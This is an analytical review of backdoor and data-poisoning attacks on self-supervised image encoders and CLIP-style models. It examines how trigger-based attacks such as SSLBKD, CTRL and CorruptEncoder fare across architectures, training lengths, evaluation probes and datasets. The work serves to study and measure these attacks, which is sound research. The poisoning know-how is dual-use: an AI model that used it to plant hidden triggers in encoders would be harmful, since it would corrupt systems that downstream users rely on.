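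The final checkpoint is closer to what matters in practice than the checkpoint where the attack works best, since the victim decides when to stop and has no reason to stop there. But its relevance depends on the length of the run. Zhang and colleagues report final figures after 200 epochs and Chen and colleagues after 300, while a victim who stops training when clean accuracy levels off might stop at neither point. It would be most useful to report both ASR and clean accuracy throughout training, so that readers can look up the ASR at whatever accuracy they would accept.

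### Epochs, update steps and presentations

"Longer" can mean three different things. An epoch is one pass through the dataset. An update step is one change to the weights, made after one batch of images. A presentation is one occasion on which the training program draws a particular image. For $N$ training images, $M$ of them poisoned, a batch size of $B$ and $E$ epochs,

$$\text{update steps} = \frac{E\,N}{B}, \qquad \text{presentations of poisoned images} = E\,M$$

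In the standard experiment, each of the 650 poisoned images appears once per epoch for 200 epochs, or 130,000 times in total. The encoder processes two augmented copies each time, which makes 260,000 altered views. This is as much poison as one epoch on ImageNet-100 would contain if every image were poisoned.

The table applies the formulas to three published setups and one hypothetical run. The hypothetical run uses a dataset the size of DINOv2's, and its batch size and number of passes are illustrative.

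| Run | Poisoned images | Epochs | Batch size | Update steps | Presentations of poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues, MoCo v2, ImageNet-100 | 650 | 200 | 256 | about 102,000 | 130,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, MoCo v2, ImageNet-100 | 650 | 300 | 512 | about 76,000 | 195,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 300 | 512 | about 29,000 | 150,000 |
| Invented: 142 million images | 650 | 10 | 3,000 | about 473,000 | 6,500 |

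Chen and colleagues trained for 50% more epochs than Saha and colleagues but made 25% fewer updates, because their batches were twice as large. Whether their training was longer depends on whether epochs or updates matter for the backdoor, and the published runs don't separate the effects of the two.

The counts diverge much further in the invented run, which has nearly five times as many update steps as Saha and colleagues' run but a twentieth of the poisoned presentations. On ImageNet-100, a batch of 256 contains more than one poisoned image on average. In the invented run, one appears about every 73 steps, with only clean images in between. To reach 130,000 presentations in ten passes, the attacker would need 13,000 poisoned images, which is still only 0.009% of the dataset.

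Fewer repetitions probably hurt attacks that rely on random crops happening to show separate halves of a picture. By the earlier estimate, at most about 14% of crop pairs do this, which gives up to 28 useful pairs per poisoned image over 200 epochs but only one or two over ten. Rarer poisoned images could help the attacker, though, because SimCLR pushes different images in a batch apart. In a batch of 512 at a 0.5% poison rate, a poisoned image has a 92% chance of sharing the batch with at least one other. In the invented run the chance is about 1.4%, so the repulsion between poisoned images would nearly vanish.

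Longer training also has a different effect when data are plentiful. In the laboratory, extra epochs repeat the poisoned images along with the clean ones. A company with billions of images can instead train longer on new ones, and if these are clean, the extra steps add no poisoned examples.

An experimenter could isolate the effect of repetition without using more computation. Training on 400 ImageNet classes, about 520,000 images, for 50 epochs with 2,600 poisoned images would match Saha and colleagues' run in poison rate, update steps and poisoned presentations. But the encoder would train on each poisoned image 50 times instead of 200. Since 2,600 is twice the size of the target class, the test would need an attack like CorruptEncoder, which can make more poisoned images than the class contains.

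## Do vision transformers and larger models learn the backdoor as ResNet-18 does?

Vision transformers can learn the backdoor, although one result in the original SSLBKD paper seems to suggest that they resist it. Saha and colleagues trained an MAE with a ViT-B encoder on poisoned images. Averaged over ten targets, the poison raised the number of triggered test images assigned to the target class from 13 to only 82 out of 4,950. That is an ASR of 1.7%, compared with 9.3% for MoCo v2 and 29.1% for BYOL, both on ResNet-18.

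The MAE's resistance varied by target. Its false positives rose from 52 to 291 for gas masks and from 29 to 180 for ambulances. The poisoned MoCo v2 encoder produced fewer on both targets, 235 and 103. Averaged over all ten targets, though, the MAE classified about 55% of triggered pictures correctly with or without poison in its training data, while BYOL's accuracy on them fell from 53% to 39%.

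### What changed besides the architecture

The MAE experiment differed from the ResNet-18 experiments in nearly every respect:

| | MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ResNet-18, about 11 million parameters | ViT-B, about 86 million parameters |
| Training task | match two copies of an image | reconstruct the hidden three quarters of an image |
| Pretraining | 200 epochs | 800 epochs |
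| Training on labels | linear classifier on a frozen encoder | whole network, 100 epochs |

While fine-tuning the MAE, Saha and colleagues also blended images together, pasted pieces of one image into another and blanked out random rectangles. These augmentations discourage a network from relying on any one small region, such as a trigger. They offer two explanations for the weak attack, the training task and the fine-tuning, and neither involves the transformer architecture.

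Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) tested several of these differences on a single architecture, ViT-B, in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*. They needed poisoned encoders to test a defence, so they trained some as MAEs and some with MoCo v3, a contrastive-style method, on poisoned ImageNet-100. The table gives their results at a poison rate of 0.5%, with 1% of the labels.

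| Pretraining of the ViT-B | Training on labels | Targets | False positives | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | linear probe | 10 | 1,709 | 34.5% |
| MoCo v3 | fine-tuning | 10 | 686 | 13.9% |
| MAE | fine-tuning | 4 | 98 | 2.0% |
| MAE | fine-tuning with mixing and erasing | 4 | 63 | 1.3% |

The count falls 27-fold from the top row to the bottom, although every row uses the same architecture. Replacing the linear probe with fine-tuning divides the count by 2.5, replacing MoCo v3 with MAE divides it by 7, and adding the mixing and erasing divides it by about 1.5. The choice of training task seems to matter most, but a linear probe and a gentler fine-tuning recipe would probably have made the original MAE result look less reassuring.

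The factor of 7 is uncertain for two reasons. The MAE figures cover only four targets (Rottweiler, tabby cat, ambulance and laptop), though these do not seem unusual, since the MoCo v3 encoders with a linear probe averaged 1,672 false positives on those four and 1,709 on all ten. The more serious problem is that Tejankar and colleagues fine-tuned the MAE encoders for 90 epochs and the MoCo v3 encoders for 30. If more training on clean labels erodes the backdoor further, part of the factor of 7 comes from the extra epochs.

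The MAE result itself seems reproducible. Saha and colleagues had counted an average of 68 false positives on the same four targets, close to the 63 in the bottom row.

An MAE's training task may encourage the backdoor less, because it never requires two pictures to have similar features. The encoder also sees only about a quarter of the 16 to 25 patches, out of 196, that the 50-pixel trigger touches in a 224-pixel picture. The network could still learn some association, because a visible piece of trigger in the poisoned data helps predict that the hidden patches show a Rottweiler, but it helps little when parts of the dog are also visible. This explanation is a guess, though it would account for a small, nonzero effect.

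Some evidence from ResNet-18 also suggests that the training task matters. Saha and colleagues ran the same attack on two older self-supervised methods that don't pull copies of a picture together. Jigsaw trains a network to reorder the shuffled tiles of a picture, and RotNet trains it to recognise how far a picture has been turned. With a linear probe on 1% of the labels, the poison raised the count from 47 to 58 for Jigsaw and from 49 to 63 for RotNet. With 10% of the labels, the count didn't rise. However, these encoders had a clean accuracy of only about 20% with 1% of the labels, so they may have learned too little to pick up a backdoor.

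### One ViT-B against two ResNet-18s

Tejankar and colleagues also ran the attack on ResNet-18, using the same ten pairs of target class and trigger. They trained a linear probe on 1% of the labels and averaged the results over five probe runs with different random seeds. Only the probe's seed varied, so the averages don't measure how much the result would change if the encoder were pretrained again.

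| Encoder | Method | Poison rate | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR on clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | MoCo v3 | 0.5% | 70.6% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| ViT-B | MoCo v3 | 1% | 70.7% | 51.2% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-18 | MoCo v2 | 0.5% | 50.0% | 14.2% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-18 | BYOL | 0.5% | 66.5% | 42.0% | 0.5% |

ViT-B trained with MoCo v3 and ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v2 are the closest available comparison with the training method held fixed. At a poison rate of 0.5%, ViT-B was more vulnerable on all ten targets, by an average of 20 points (95% interval roughly 12 to 29). At 1%, the nearest ResNet-18 figure is 34.0%, from Saha and colleagues using MoCo v2, compared with 51.2% for ViT-B. Tejankar and colleagues describe ViT-B as "easy to backdoor" and used it to find poisoned images that they couldn't find with ResNet-18 and MoCo v2.

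MoCo v3, however, differs from MoCo v2 in ways that bring it closer to BYOL. It drops the queue of features from earlier batches and adds a small prediction network like BYOL's. The ResNet-18 trained with BYOL had three times the ASR of the one trained with MoCo v2, and the ViT-B's ASR lies between the two. The change of method could therefore account for the whole gap between the ViT-B and the MoCo v2 ResNet-18.

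The results for individual targets leave the same doubt:

| Target class | ResNet-18, MoCo v2 | ResNet-18, BYOL | ViT-B, MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lobster | 32.3% | 42.2% | 52.2% |
| Gas mask | 11.3% | 55.0% | 51.7% |
| Tabby cat | 38.4% | 47.2% | 47.6% |
| Laptop | 9.4% | 7.2% | 43.9% |
| Vacuum cleaner | 8.6% | 64.8% | 37.3% |
| Goose | 3.9% | 68.5% | 34.2% |
| Rottweiler | 22.1% | 38.9% | 28.5% |
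| Pirate ship | 11.6% | 49.3% | 18.5% |
| Pickup truck | 2.3% | 28.9% | 16.3% |
| Ambulance | 2.1% | 18.1% | 15.1% |

The ResNet-18 trained with BYOL had a higher ASR than the ViT-B on seven of the ten targets. Its ASR was 7.5 points higher on average, but the 95% interval runs from about 23 points higher to about 8 points lower, so the ten targets don't show which model is easier to attack. The BYOL results alone give no reason to think that transformers are especially easy or hard to attack.

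### How much the same recipe varies

The ResNet-18 runs also repeat the original SSLBKD experiment, because Tejankar and colleagues used its pretraining code without changes. The average ASR rose from 9.3% in the original to 14.2% in the repeat with MoCo v2, and from 29.1% to 42.0% with BYOL. The linear probes differed, which may account for some of the rise. A difference between architectures means little unless it is large compared with these shifts of 5 and 13 points.

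The ASRs for individual targets changed much more. With BYOL, the ASR for vacuum cleaners rose from 5.8% in the original experiment to 64.8% in the repeat, while for laptops it fell from 36.8% to 7.2%. The rank correlation between the ten targets' ASRs in the two experiments (1 for an identical order, 0 for no relation) is about 0.3. With MoCo v2 it is about 0.8, and tabby cats and lobsters had the highest and second-highest ASRs both times. Whether an attacker can find a good target class by trying several on a small encoder therefore seems to depend on the training method.

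The ranking of targets partly carried over from ResNet-18 to ViT-B. The ViT-B ranking has a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the MoCo v2 ranking and about 0.3 with the BYOL ranking, though ten targets are too few for a precise estimate. Tabby cats, the best target on the small MoCo v2 encoder, were the third best on the transformer.

Differences between recipes can be larger still, enough to move ResNet-18 from well below the ViT-B to well above it. For SSLBKD on ResNet-18 with MoCo v2, Zhang and colleagues measured 5.5% and Chen and colleagues reported 50.9%, while the ViT-B's figure was 34.5%.

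### Convolutional networks compared with each other

Li and colleagues tested CTRL on four convolutional networks, changing only the encoder. They trained each network with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 at a 1% poison rate. MobileNet-V2, SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet-V2 are compact networks designed mainly for phones and other small devices. The parameter counts in the table are for the standard versions.

| Encoder | Parameters | Clean accuracy | ASR |
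|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | about 11 million | 80.5% | 85.3% |
| MobileNet-V2 | about 3.5 million | 76.4% | 79.8% |
| SqueezeNet | about 1.2 million | 74.7% | 54.8% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | about 2.3 million | 76.2% | 38.3% |

The paper concludes that CTRL shows "insensitivity to the encoder model", which understates the 47-point range in ASR across the four networks. Leaving out the test pictures that already belong to the target class would lower ShuffleNet-V2's ASR further, to about 31%. The attack works on all four networks, but an attacker who had tested it only on ResNet-18 would have overestimated its success on ShuffleNet-V2 by more than a factor of two.

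Clean accuracy does not explain the range of ASRs. MobileNet-V2 and ShuffleNet-V2 had clean accuracies within 0.2 points of each other, but their ASRs differed by 41.5 points. The networks may differ in how well they pick up fine colour detail like CTRL's ripple, or the gap may be ordinary variation between runs. Li and colleagues give only one figure per network, and two of their experiments on ResNet-18 at the same trigger strength differed by 31 points. Three or four runs per network would show which explanation is right, and these encoders take little compute to train.

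Chen and colleagues also tested Noisy Alignment on several architectures and concluded that it generalises across them. Given how much the ASR varied in the CTRL test, that conclusion is useful only alongside the ASR for each network, because an attack can work on every architecture and still succeed twice as often on one as on another.

### A transformer that had learned very little

Chen and colleagues obtained a much higher ASR on a transformer when they extended Noisy Alignment to training on captioned images. They trained a CLIP model from scratch for 50 epochs on 50,000 image–caption pairs from the web. Its image encoder was a ViT-B/32, which divides an image into patches of 32×32 pixels. The model reached 16.2% accuracy and an ASR of 93.1%. They appear to have poisoned 250 of the pairs, which they describe as 0.05% of the training set, although 250 of 50,000 is 0.5%.

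This is weak evidence that transformers learn backdoors easily, mainly because the model was so poor. It misclassified about 84% of ordinary pictures, so the trigger rarely had to change a correct answer. The encoder also barely recognised objects, so the object in a triggered picture did little to counteract the trigger.

The captions also make the attack easier, because an attacker who can write them can attach the name of the target class to a triggered picture, much as in older attacks on supervised learning. An attacker who poisons images without text can't do this. Chen and colleagues give no result for a convolutional network trained on the same pairs, so the experiment can't show what the transformer contributed.

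The 16.2% accuracy is puzzlingly high for a model trained on only 50,000 pairs. Models of this kind usually score only around 20% on the thousand ImageNet classes after training on the full set of three million pairs from which those 50,000 came. The test may have been easier than it sounds.

Poor encoders can also mislead in the other direction. Tejankar and colleagues measured a ResNet-18 at intervals while they trained it with BYOL on data with poisoned Rottweilers:

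| Epoch | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27.2% | 1.5% |
| 40 | 43.6% | 7.9% |
| 60 | 53.1% | 63.5% |
| 100 | 60.9% | 54.3% |
| 200 | 66.4% | 38.9% |

This encoder looked immune at epoch 20 but was at its most vulnerable at epoch 60. With ambulances as the target, the ASR was only 5.7% at epoch 60 and peaked at 21.0% at epoch 100. Two architectures that learn at different speeds could therefore have very different ASRs after the same number of epochs, even if both would eventually pass through the same stages. A comparison of architectures needs the ASR throughout training, or at least at matched clean accuracy.

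Besides the model trained from scratch, Chen and colleagues attacked two good transformers, OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP, by fine-tuning them on poisoned pairs. Both used a ViT-B with 16-pixel patches. After the attack, CLIP had an accuracy of 60.2% and an ASR of 100%, and SigLIP had 65.1% and 99.0%. These results show that a good transformer can hold a backdoor, but as with DEFUSE's CLIP encoder, the poison came only after the original training.

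### Size as a separate question

None of the comparisons above isolates the effect of size. ViT-B has about eight times as many parameters as ResNet-18, but it also processes images differently, and the experimenters trained it with different methods. The CTRL test includes only networks smaller than ResNet-18, and they also differ in design. If size alone made networks easier to attack, ShuffleNet-V2 should have been easier to attack than the smaller SqueezeNet, but it was harder.

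Sun and colleagues' ResNet-34 has the same basic design as ResNet-18 and about twice the parameters, but their setup differs from the other groups' in too many ways for a comparison to show the effect of depth.

Larger networks could be either easier or harder to backdoor. A larger network can learn rare patterns more easily without giving up anything else, which should help the attacker. But it also tends to recognise objects better, which may hinder the attacker because the object in a triggered picture competes with the trigger.

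Chen and colleagues tested several target classes at once, each with its own trigger. With SimSiam, Noisy Alignment's ASR was 97–98% with two targets and 93–94% with four. They attribute the drop to more objectives having to share the network's capacity. If they are right, a larger encoder should learn more backdoors at once. But the ASR with a single target was 97.1%, no higher than with two, and the four-target runs used a different mix of classes. Differences between classes could easily produce a gap of four points.

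### An experiment that would separate the factors

The published results for SSLBKD on ImageNet-100 at a 0.5% poison rate fill three of the four cells that a comparison of architecture and training task needs, and they do so with different evaluations:

| | Matching two copies | Reconstructing hidden patches |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 14.2% (MoCo v2) and 42.0% (BYOL), linear probe | – |
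| Transformer | 34.5% with a linear probe, 13.9% with fine-tuning (MoCo v3) | 2.0%, fine-tuning (MAE) |

Let $s_{a,m}$ be the average ASR for architecture $a$ and training method $m$, with the same targets, poison and evaluation in every cell. The effect of the architecture under one method is

$$\Delta_m = s_{\text{transformer},m} - s_{\text{convolutional},m}$$

If $\Delta_m$ is about the same for both methods, we can call transformers more vulnerable or less vulnerable in general. If $\Delta_{\text{matching}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{reconstructing}}$ differ, the answer depends on the training method. We can't compute either value from the current results, because they don't cover reconstruction on a convolutional network and cover MoCo v3 only on the transformer.

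The useful addition that needs the least compute would be a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v3 on the same ten poisoned datasets. It would separate the effect of replacing MoCo v2 with MoCo v3 from the effect of changing the architecture. If each run took the 48 GPU-hours that Saha and colleagues needed for BYOL, training ten poisoned encoders and a clean one would take about 530 GPU-hours.

The full design needs a convolutional network that can learn by reconstruction. This is awkward with ordinary convolutions, which mix hidden and visible areas of the picture. ConvNeXt V2, a family of convolutional networks from 2023, avoids this by skipping the hidden areas during pretraining. Its Base version has about 89 million parameters, almost the same as ViT-B, so size would be nearly constant too. An experimenter would train both networks with MoCo v3 and with masked reconstruction, then test each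 encoder with both a linear probe and fine-tuning, because an MAE does badly under a linear probe with few labels. The epochs and augmentations would be the same for every encoder.

Each of the four cells needs ten poisoned encoders, one per target, and one clean encoder, for a total of 44. At the 120 GPU-hours that Saha and colleagues report for one MAE, training them would take about 5,300 GPU-hours. Judging by the spread between targets in the ResNet-18 and ViT-B results, ten targets would be enough to detect a gap of roughly 10 to 15 points. Smaller gaps would require more targets or repeated pretraining runs.

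The effect of size could be tested afterwards within one family. ConvNeXt V2 comes in versions from about 4 million to more than 600 million parameters. Training three or four of them with one method on the same poisoned images would show whether the ASR rises or falls as the network grows. The smaller versions would take much less compute to train than the Base network.

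## Does the linear probe predict what happens in other uses of the encoder?

A linear probe gives a fair idea of the danger when the user freezes the encoder and classifies images into classes that include the attacker's target. It is a poorer guide when the user trains the encoder further, works with other classes, or needs something other than one label per image.

The probe's formula shows why. Let $\delta(x) = f(x \oplus p) - f(x)$ be the change that the trigger makes to an image's features. On a triggered image, the classifier prefers the target class $t$ to another class $c$ when

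$$(w_t - w_c)\cdot f(x) + (b_t - b_c) + (w_t - w_c)\cdot \delta(x) > 0$$

The first two terms are the classifier's score for $t$ minus its score for $c$ on the clean image, which is negative if it correctly scores $c$ higher. The last term is the change the trigger causes in that difference. The trigger therefore affects the ASR only through the part of the feature shift that lies along $w_t - w_c$. A trigger could move the features a long way in another direction without raising the ASR, but the same shift might greatly affect a user whose classifier has different classes and therefore different weights.

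| Use of the encoder | What the user trains | Does the encoder change? | How to score an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | one set of weights per class | no | ASR |
| Nearest neighbours | nothing | no | ASR |
| Small nonlinear classifier | a network with one or two hidden layers | no | ASR |
| Fine-tuning | classifier and encoder | yes | ASR |
| Transfer to another dataset | any of the above | sometimes | ASR if the target class exists there, otherwise lost accuracy |
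| Detection or segmentation | a network that labels boxes or pixels | often | missed or invented objects, mislabeled pixels |

Freezing the encoder is convenient in the laboratory and also realistic. Meta, for example, presents DINOv2 as an encoder that people can use without fine-tuning.

The three classifiers for frozen encoders may give different results. When Li and colleagues strengthened CTRL's trigger, the share of target-class pictures among a triggered picture's nearest neighbours began to fall before the ASR of their two-layer classifier did, so a nearest-neighbour test might have shown a weaker attack. A two-layer network's decision boundaries can also curve in regions where it has no training data, and training on clean labeled pictures provides no data in the region where the triggered pictures lie. Running all three classifiers on one saved encoder would take minutes and require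 no new pretraining.

### More labels, more false positives

Saha and colleagues evaluated their poisoned encoders with 1% and 10% of the ImageNet-100 labels. More labels made the classifiers more accurate on ordinary pictures but also easier to attack.

| Method | Labels | False positives | ASR | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy, triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 1% | 461 | 9.3% | 50.1% | 42.5% |
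| MoCo v2 | 10% | 606 | 12.2% | 61.6% | 51.0% |
| BYOL | 1% | 1,442 | 29.1% | 61.6% | 38.9% |
| BYOL | 10% | 1,872 | 37.8% | 72.7% | 40.2% |
| MSF | 1% | 830 | 16.8% | 60.1% | 39.6% |
| MSF | 10% | 1,491 | 30.1% | 68.4% | 40.6% |

With the poisoned BYOL encoder, the extra labels added 11 points of accuracy on ordinary pictures but only about one on triggered pictures. With the clean BYOL encoder, they added 13 points on triggered pictures. The clean encoders produced between 13 and 23 false positives at both label counts, so the increase in false positives on the poisoned encoders comes from the poison.

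Results for individual targets changed much more than the averages. MSF's ASR for geese rose from 12% to 68%. For Rottweilers, the MSF encoder had seemed unaffected with 1% of the labels, producing 14 false positives, but with 10% it produced 382, against 21 for the clean encoder. The probe trained on 1% of the labels had missed a backdoor that was already in the features. False positives rose in 23 of the 30 combinations of method and target, but some results fell a lot. For example, BYOL's ASR for ambulances dropped from 18.5% to 8.7%.

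Li and colleagues also saw CTRL's ASR rise with the number of labels. They explain that pretraining has already mixed the triggered images with the target class in feature space, so more labels make the classifier more likely to assign that region to the target class. This is plausible given the sizes involved. A ResNet-18 outputs 512 features, so a linear probe for 100 classes has 51,300 parameters, and 1% of the labels supplies about 1,270 images to fit them. The weights for Rottweiler then depend heavily on which 13 Rottweiler images are sampled. With about 130 images per class, the weights should line up better with whatever the encoder treats as a Rottweiler, including the trigger.

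Training length could also contribute to the rise. If the batch size and number of epochs stay fixed, a probe trained on ten times as many labels gets ten times as many updates. Training the 1% probe for ten times as many epochs would show how much of the rise comes from the extra updates.

A single attack success rate (ASR) from a probe with few labels can understate what the encoder has learned. Zhang and colleagues say that SSLBKD's false positives amount to an ASR of less than 10%. That is true for MoCo v2 with 1% of the labels, but not for BYOL or MSF, or for MoCo v2 with 10%.

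All of these probes were also trained only on clean pictures. A company that labels a sample of its own web crawl might include some poisoned pictures, and its classifier could then learn the link between trigger and class directly.

### Fine-tuning the whole encoder

Li and colleagues compared training only the classifier with training the whole model, using CTRL against SimCLR on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger strength | What they trained | Clean accuracy | ASR |
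|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | classifier only | 80.6% | 67.3% |
| 50 | whole model | 84.4% | 65.1% |
| 100 | classifier only | 81.1% | 86.3% |
| 100 | whole model | 84.5% | 71.7% |

Li and colleagues call the effect of fine-tuning on the attack success rate (ASR) modest, citing a drop of 2.2 points with the weaker trigger. With the stronger trigger, the drop was 14.6 points. Doubling the trigger's strength raised the ASR by 19 points when the encoder stayed frozen and by 6.6 points when it was fine-tuned. An attacker who can choose a strong trigger would therefore lose more than 2.2 points to fine-tuning.

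The fine-tuning was probably very light. Li and colleagues' default is 50 labeled pictures per class, batches of 512 and 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10 that is 500 pictures, which fit in one batch, so each epoch is one update. If they kept these settings when fine-tuning the whole model, the encoder's weights changed only 20 times after pretraining. The test shows that a CTRL backdoor can survive brief fine-tuning, but it is little evidence of what would happen over thousands of steps.

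Fine-tuning had a larger effect on Tejankar and colleagues' ViT-B encoders, where fine-tuning with 1% of the labels cut SSLBKD's ASR by more than half. This doesn't conflict with Li and colleagues' result, because their test used a different attack, architecture and amount of fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on clean images does not directly train the encoder to remove a backdoor. None of the images contains the trigger, so the encoder's response to it does not affect the training loss. The backdoor weakens only as a side effect, when the updates change weights that the encoder uses both to respond to the trigger and to recognize ordinary objects. How much it weakens should depend on how far the weights move, and therefore on the learning rate, the number of updates and the augmentations.

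With a frozen encoder, more labels mostly helped the attacker, but with fine-tuning they usually mean more updates, which could help the victim. Neither fine-tuning test above can show which effect is larger, because both used few labels.

An experimenter with a saved encoder could plot the ASR after 1, 10, 30 and 100 epochs of fine-tuning, at several label counts, using a small fraction of the computation that pretraining took. Fine-tuning on 1,270 images for 100 epochs passes 127,000 images through the network, whereas 200 epochs of pretraining on ImageNet-100 pass about 50 million augmented copies through it.

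### Other datasets and missing target classes

Most studies classify the same dataset they used for pretraining, so the user's task always includes the target class. Zhang and colleagues are an exception. They pretrained on 100 ImageNet classes (set A) and then built classifiers for those classes, another 100 ImageNet classes (set B), Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds of cats and dogs) and Oxford Flowers (102 kinds of flower).

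| Classification task | Target class | CorruptEncoder | PoisonedEncoder, with a patch | CTRL | SSLBKD | Clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, set A | Greater Swiss Mountain dog | 96.2% | 76.7% | 28.8% | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet, set B | African hunting dog | 89.9% | 53.2% | 20.5% | 14.3% | 0.4% |
| Pets | Havanese | 72.1% | 45.8% | 35.4% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Flowers | lotus | 89.0% | 44.4% | 18.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

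CorruptEncoder remained effective on every task, but the attacker in this experiment knows the user's task and picks a target class from it. The poisoned pictures contain objects of that class, which adds the class to the pretraining data. The table shows that a backdoor can work on a class missing from the clean pretraining data, but not what happens when the attacker guesses the user's classes wrong.

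The comparison on Pets and Flowers also puts SSLBKD and CTRL at a disadvantage. Both attacks need hundreds of pictures of the target class. These datasets have too few, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the same pictures until they had enough, which may partly explain the low scores.

CorruptEncoder's lower ASR on Pets probably comes from its reliance on three reference pictures. A classifier can more easily mistake these for another class when the other classes are similar breeds. CorruptEncoder+ raised the ASR on Pets from 72.1% to 93.6% by using five extra pictures of Havanese.

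Once the target class was present, the other classes made little difference. In another test, Zhang and colleagues attacked three tasks that all included the target class, African hunting dog, and the ASRs were 89.9%, 92.7% and 90.4%.

Noisy Alignment also weakens when the task changes. Chen and colleagues tested it on a hundred ImageNet classes that do not overlap with those of the pretraining set, and both clean accuracy and the attack's success fell. They attribute this to features that suit the new classes less well. Similarly, between Zhang and colleagues' two ImageNet sets, clean accuracy fell by eight points and CorruptEncoder's ASR by six.

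For tasks that lack the target class, Li and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy instead of ASR. They pretrained SimCLR on CIFAR-100 with CTRL's poison, then built a classifier for CIFAR-10. It correctly classified 55.7% of ordinary images and 20.5% of triggered ones. They also found that classifiers tended to assign triggered images to classes related to the missing target, such as "bus", "pickup truck" or "train" when the target was "truck". This example fits transfer in the opposite direction, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, since CIFAR-100 has those three classes but no general "truck" class.

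Some of the 35-point loss may not come from the poison, because the ripple itself can make pictures harder to recognise. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs with blur, where CTRL's backdoor nearly disappeared, the ripple still cut the MoCo v2 classifier's accuracy from 82.3% to 63.7%. With BYOL and SimSiam, the loss was three or four points. Li and colleagues give no accuracy for a clean encoder on triggered pictures in the transfer test, so we can't tell how much of the loss the poison caused.

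Subtracting the clean encoder's loss, as in Saha and colleagues' comparisons, would isolate that share. If $A$ is accuracy on ordinary pictures and $A^{\oplus}$ is accuracy on triggered ones, then

$$\text{extra loss} = (A_{\text{poisoned}} - A^{\oplus}_{\text{poisoned}}) - (A_{\text{clean}} - A^{\oplus}_{\text{clean}})$$

For SSLBKD with MoCo v2 and 1% of the labels, this gives (50.1 − 42.5) − (49.9 − 47.0) = 4.7 points.

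An attacker who doesn't know the user's classes might instead try to do general damage. Saha and colleagues tested this by pasting the trigger onto 5% of the ImageNet-100 training images, about 6,500 chosen at random from every class. The extra loss averaged 4.0 points over five patches, and one patch accounted for nearly three quarters of it. They describe the damage as much lower than in the targeted attack, but for MoCo v2 the two are close, though the untargeted attack used ten times as many poisoned images. Spreading the trigger over random classes therefore looks like a poor strategy, at least for this method and patch attack.

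### Detection, segmentation and captions

To illustrate the danger of backdoors, Saha and colleagues describe a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian when somebody shows it a trigger, but their experiments all measure classification. Detection and segmentation differ from classification in their outputs as well as their datasets, since a detector draws boxes around objects and a segmentation model labels every pixel. An attacker might want the detector to miss a real object or report one that isn't there, and a classification ASR measures neither.

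The linear probe also discards information about where in a picture the trigger acts. For a picture of 224×224 pixels, a ResNet-18 produces a grid of 7×7 cells, each with its own features $g_j(x)$, and averages them:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{j=1}^{49} g_j(x)$$

A 50-pixel patch overlaps between four and nine of the 49 cells. A large change in those few cells or a small change in all 49 could produce the same change in the average, and the ASR would be identical. In segmentation, the large local change might cause errors only around the patch, while the small change everywhere could affect labels across the picture. Comparing the grids for the same picture with and without the trigger would show which change occurred.

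Models trained on images and captions, such as CLIP, can also be used to classify pictures without labeled examples. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a Rottweiler", and chooses the one whose features are closest to the picture's, so the sentences' features take the place of the probe's weights.

A result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that this method and a linear probe could disagree completely. They trained CLIP-style models on 500,000 image–caption pairs, 500 of them poisoned, and tested the image encoders with a linear classifier. An earlier attack by Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis, which pairs triggered images with captions naming the target class, had an ASR of 94% for street signs, 96% for ski masks and 0% for Rottweilers. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model doesn't learn to connect the target class's name with its appearance when few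 clean pairs show and name that class.

On that account, the triggered images may well be encoded close to the sentence about Rottweilers, while photographs of real Rottweilers are encoded elsewhere. The linear probe learns its classes from photographs, so the attack fails by that measure, but a user who classifies images by comparing them with sentences could get "Rottweiler" for most triggered pictures. Checking this on the saved models would require no training, only computing the similarity between each triggered picture and each sentence.

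## Which results have been checked beyond ImageNet-100?

Researchers have checked very few of these results on anything larger than ImageNet-100. For encoders trained on images alone, the only clear test is a pair of ImageNet-1k experiments by Saha and colleagues. The other large experiments poison captioned images, which gives the attacker a much more direct way to influence the encoder. Most of the very large encoders that papers call backdoored were originally trained without the attack, and the experimenters tampered with them afterwards.

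### One class out of a thousand

In the first ImageNet-1k experiment, Saha and colleagues pasted the trigger onto all roughly 1,300 training pictures of Rottweilers (0.1% of the dataset) and trained an encoder with MoCo v2. With a linear probe trained on 1% of the labels, the ASR was 2.0% (1,013 false positives, against 52 for a clean encoder). Clean accuracy was 29.7% with the poison and 30.0% without it.

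They had also poisoned every picture of a class on ImageNet-100. Both experiments used the same number of poisoned pictures and differed mainly in how many clean pictures they included.

| | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pictures | about 1,300, all of one class | about 1,300, all of one class |
| Poison rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Targets | average over several | Rottweiler only |
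| ASR | 34.0% | 2.0% |
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 50.1% | 29.7% |
| Accuracy on triggered pictures | 31.8% | 19.5% |
| Extra loss of accuracy due to the poison | about 15 points | about 5 points |

The ASR fell by a factor of about 17 when the training set was ten times larger, which is evidence against the suggestion that a few hundred poisoned pictures might be enough in a much larger dataset. The fall probably didn't happen because the encoder trained on each poisoned picture fewer times. Saha and colleagues give a single MoCo v2 schedule of 200 epochs, and if they used it here too, the encoder trained on each one equally often in both experiments.

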